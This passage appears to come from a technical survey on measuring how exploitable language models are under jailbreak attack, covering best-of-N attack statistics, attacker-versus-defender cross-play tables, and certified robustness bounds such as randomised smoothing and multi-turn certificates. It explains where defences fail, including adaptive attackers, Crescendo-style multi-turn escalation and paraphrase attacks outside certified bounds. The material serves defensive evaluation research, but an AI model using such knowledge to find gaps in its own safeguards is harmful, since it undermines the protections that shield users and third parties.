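$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = 2\max_{y}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\big]$$

Checking single replies is enough, because a mixture's win rate is an average of its replies' win rates and can't exceed the highest. In the running example with three replies, the best reply against a uniform policy wins 52.5% of comparisons, so the gap is 0.05.

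Some papers instead report the gap of the regularised game, which can be zero even when some rival still beats the policy.

A language model has too many possible replies for researchers to compute the maximum that defines exploitability, so they measure win rates against fixed opponents instead. A win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability only when the policy wins less than half of the comparisons. INPO's length-corrected score of 42.6 on AlpacaEval means that GPT-4 Turbo's replies won 57.4% of comparisons, so INPO's exploitability in that judge's game is at least 7.4 points. SPPO's 78.1% win rate against its own starting model gives no lower bound, because another opponent could still beat SPPO every time.

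In one experiment, run for another purpose, Munos and colleagues trained a summarisation policy only against a frozen reference policy, and it won 94.3% of comparisons. The reference policy's exploitability was therefore at least 44 percentage points. The same kind of run against a finished self-play policy would test the equilibrium claim directly and would take one more round of reinforcement learning. A judge not used in training would have to compare the replies, because the new opponent could win by exploiting the preference model's errors.

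### One attempt or a hundred

An average over single attempts suits the preference game, where every comparison counts equally, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead gives each request its own success probability and treats attempts as independent only given that probability. The same 1% average can lead to very different results depending on how the probabilities vary across requests.

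| How the 1% average arises | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 63% |
| Half the requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% |

If attempts succeed 1% of the time on average, 100 independent attempts per request will succeed on at most 63% of requests. That maximum occurs when every request has the same chance of success, and finding the true figure takes repeated attempts on each request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown chances with a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, for example, the average is still 1%, but the success rate is 22% after 100 attempts and 50% after 10,000.

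Extrapolating success rates to larger numbers of attempts is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports runs of about 10,000 attempts per request, enough to settle most of a set of 400 requests. The success rate did not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had assumed. At high numbers of attempts, the curve depended on the hardest requests in the set, so a different set of 400 could give a different forecast.

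Small tests can also miss low success rates. If 100 attempts on one request all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Attackers that learn from their failures can exceed the highest success rate independent attempts can reach. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it refined one attack step by step than when it made independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

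Some evaluations instead measure how reliable an attack is. *The Great Pretender* counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. Under this rule, an attack that works half the time scores 0.1% at $k=10$, compared with 99.9% under the usual rule, which requires only one success. The strict rule would greatly understate the danger if one harmful answer is enough to do damage.

### Playing old attackers against new defenders

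Attack success during co-training can fall because the defender is improving or the attacker is getting weaker. A cross-play table distinguishes these causes by testing saved versions, or checkpoints, of the attacker against checkpoints of the defender. This invented example shows attack success rates.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Attacker 2 | 55% | 50% | 10% |
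| Attacker 3 | 15% | 55% | 40% |

During training, each attacker is tested only against the defender from its own stage, so the developer sees the attack success rate fall from 60% to 50% to 40%. But attacker 1, which barely worked against defender 2, succeeds 70% of the time against defender 3, because the defender has lost an earlier defence. Attacker 3 has also lost the ability to beat defender 1, against which both earlier attackers did well. The highest figure in each column is the best lower bound on how exploitable that defender is. These bounds are 60%, 55% and 70%, so the final defender is the most exploitable of the three by known attackers.

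GPT-Red's cross-play results, described in the previous section, show little forgetting by the attacker. Forgetting by the defender would appear in an attacker's row as success that rises again against later defenders.

Even a table that shows no sign of forgetting includes only opponents that training produced. This is like testing Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, against earlier versions of itself but not against a trained exploiter. Ma and colleagues' exploitability figure for GRTS has the same limitation.

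### Certified upper bounds for text

An upper bound on exploitability has to cover every opponent, including those nobody has tried. The safety theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC assume an attacker who may write any text, but no published certificate surveyed here covers such an attacker. Existing certificates cover prompts that differ from a given starting prompt by a few tokens or characters.

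Security researchers usually describe these bounds in terms of robustness rather than exploitability. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the result of an attack as an upper bound on robustness, or equivalently a lower bound on exploitability, and use certificates to bound robustness from below. The two bounds can be far apart. Their attack left most deterministic defences with almost no robustness, but models behind randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of the time. The researchers don't take these figures as proof of robustness, because randomness can hinder the search for an attack without removing the weakness.

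Most certificates use randomised smoothing. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a safety detector on each and averages the results. Suppose it blanks out each token with probability 0.9. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, all of them are blanked out in a given copy with probability $0.9^d$, and that copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The share of copies that the detector flags can therefore fall by at most $1-0.9^d$. If the detector flagged every copy of the original prompt, it still flags a majority after any six changes, because they lower the share by at most 47 percentage points. Seven changes could lower it by 52 points, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. To guarantee a majority after 100 changes, the system would have to blank out 99.3% of the tokens, which leaves the detector almost nothing to classify.

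Real certificates are similar in size. Chen, Wei and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 in an easier setting, where the attacker could change only a padded region of the prompt. A paraphrase can change nearly every token, so neither certificate covers it. These certificates also guarantee only the detector's verdict and don't directly limit what the language model writes.

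*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to Llama 3 itself, training the model to work with prompts that have missing tokens. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% comes from particular attacks, so it is only a lower bound on the model's exploitability. The certificate covers every attack that changes up to a limited number of tokens.

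Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. The proof for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters characters at random, assumes that changing some number $k$ of an attack's characters always makes it fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks' success rate declined smoothly as more characters changed, and the fitted curves levelled off at 1.3% and 4.3% instead of reaching zero. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In their example, with $\varepsilon$ set at 5% and $k=6$, ten altered copies of the prompt give a 95% chance of stopping the attack. But the developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, and the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt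 to the defence. A new kind of attack may have a much higher $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a benchmark of stored attacks.

Certificates weaken further over multi-turn conversations. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 95% on each turn, the guarantee falls below 90% by the third turn, to 60% over 10 turns and to 8% over 50. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) get a stronger guarantee by assuming that a safe conversation tends to stay safe. They also prove that without some such assumption, the steep decline is exact for some systems. In their experiments, the improved bound depends on an estimate of how strongly safety persists, which they make by sampling conversations.

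Their certificate covers changes of a few characters per message, but not attacks such as Crescendo, which leads a conversation towards harm in small steps. When they ran Crescendo-style attacks on six models, the measured safety rate stayed 19 to 30 points above the certified bound. Those tests show only that this attack did not break the bound, since another attack that works through meaning could do better.
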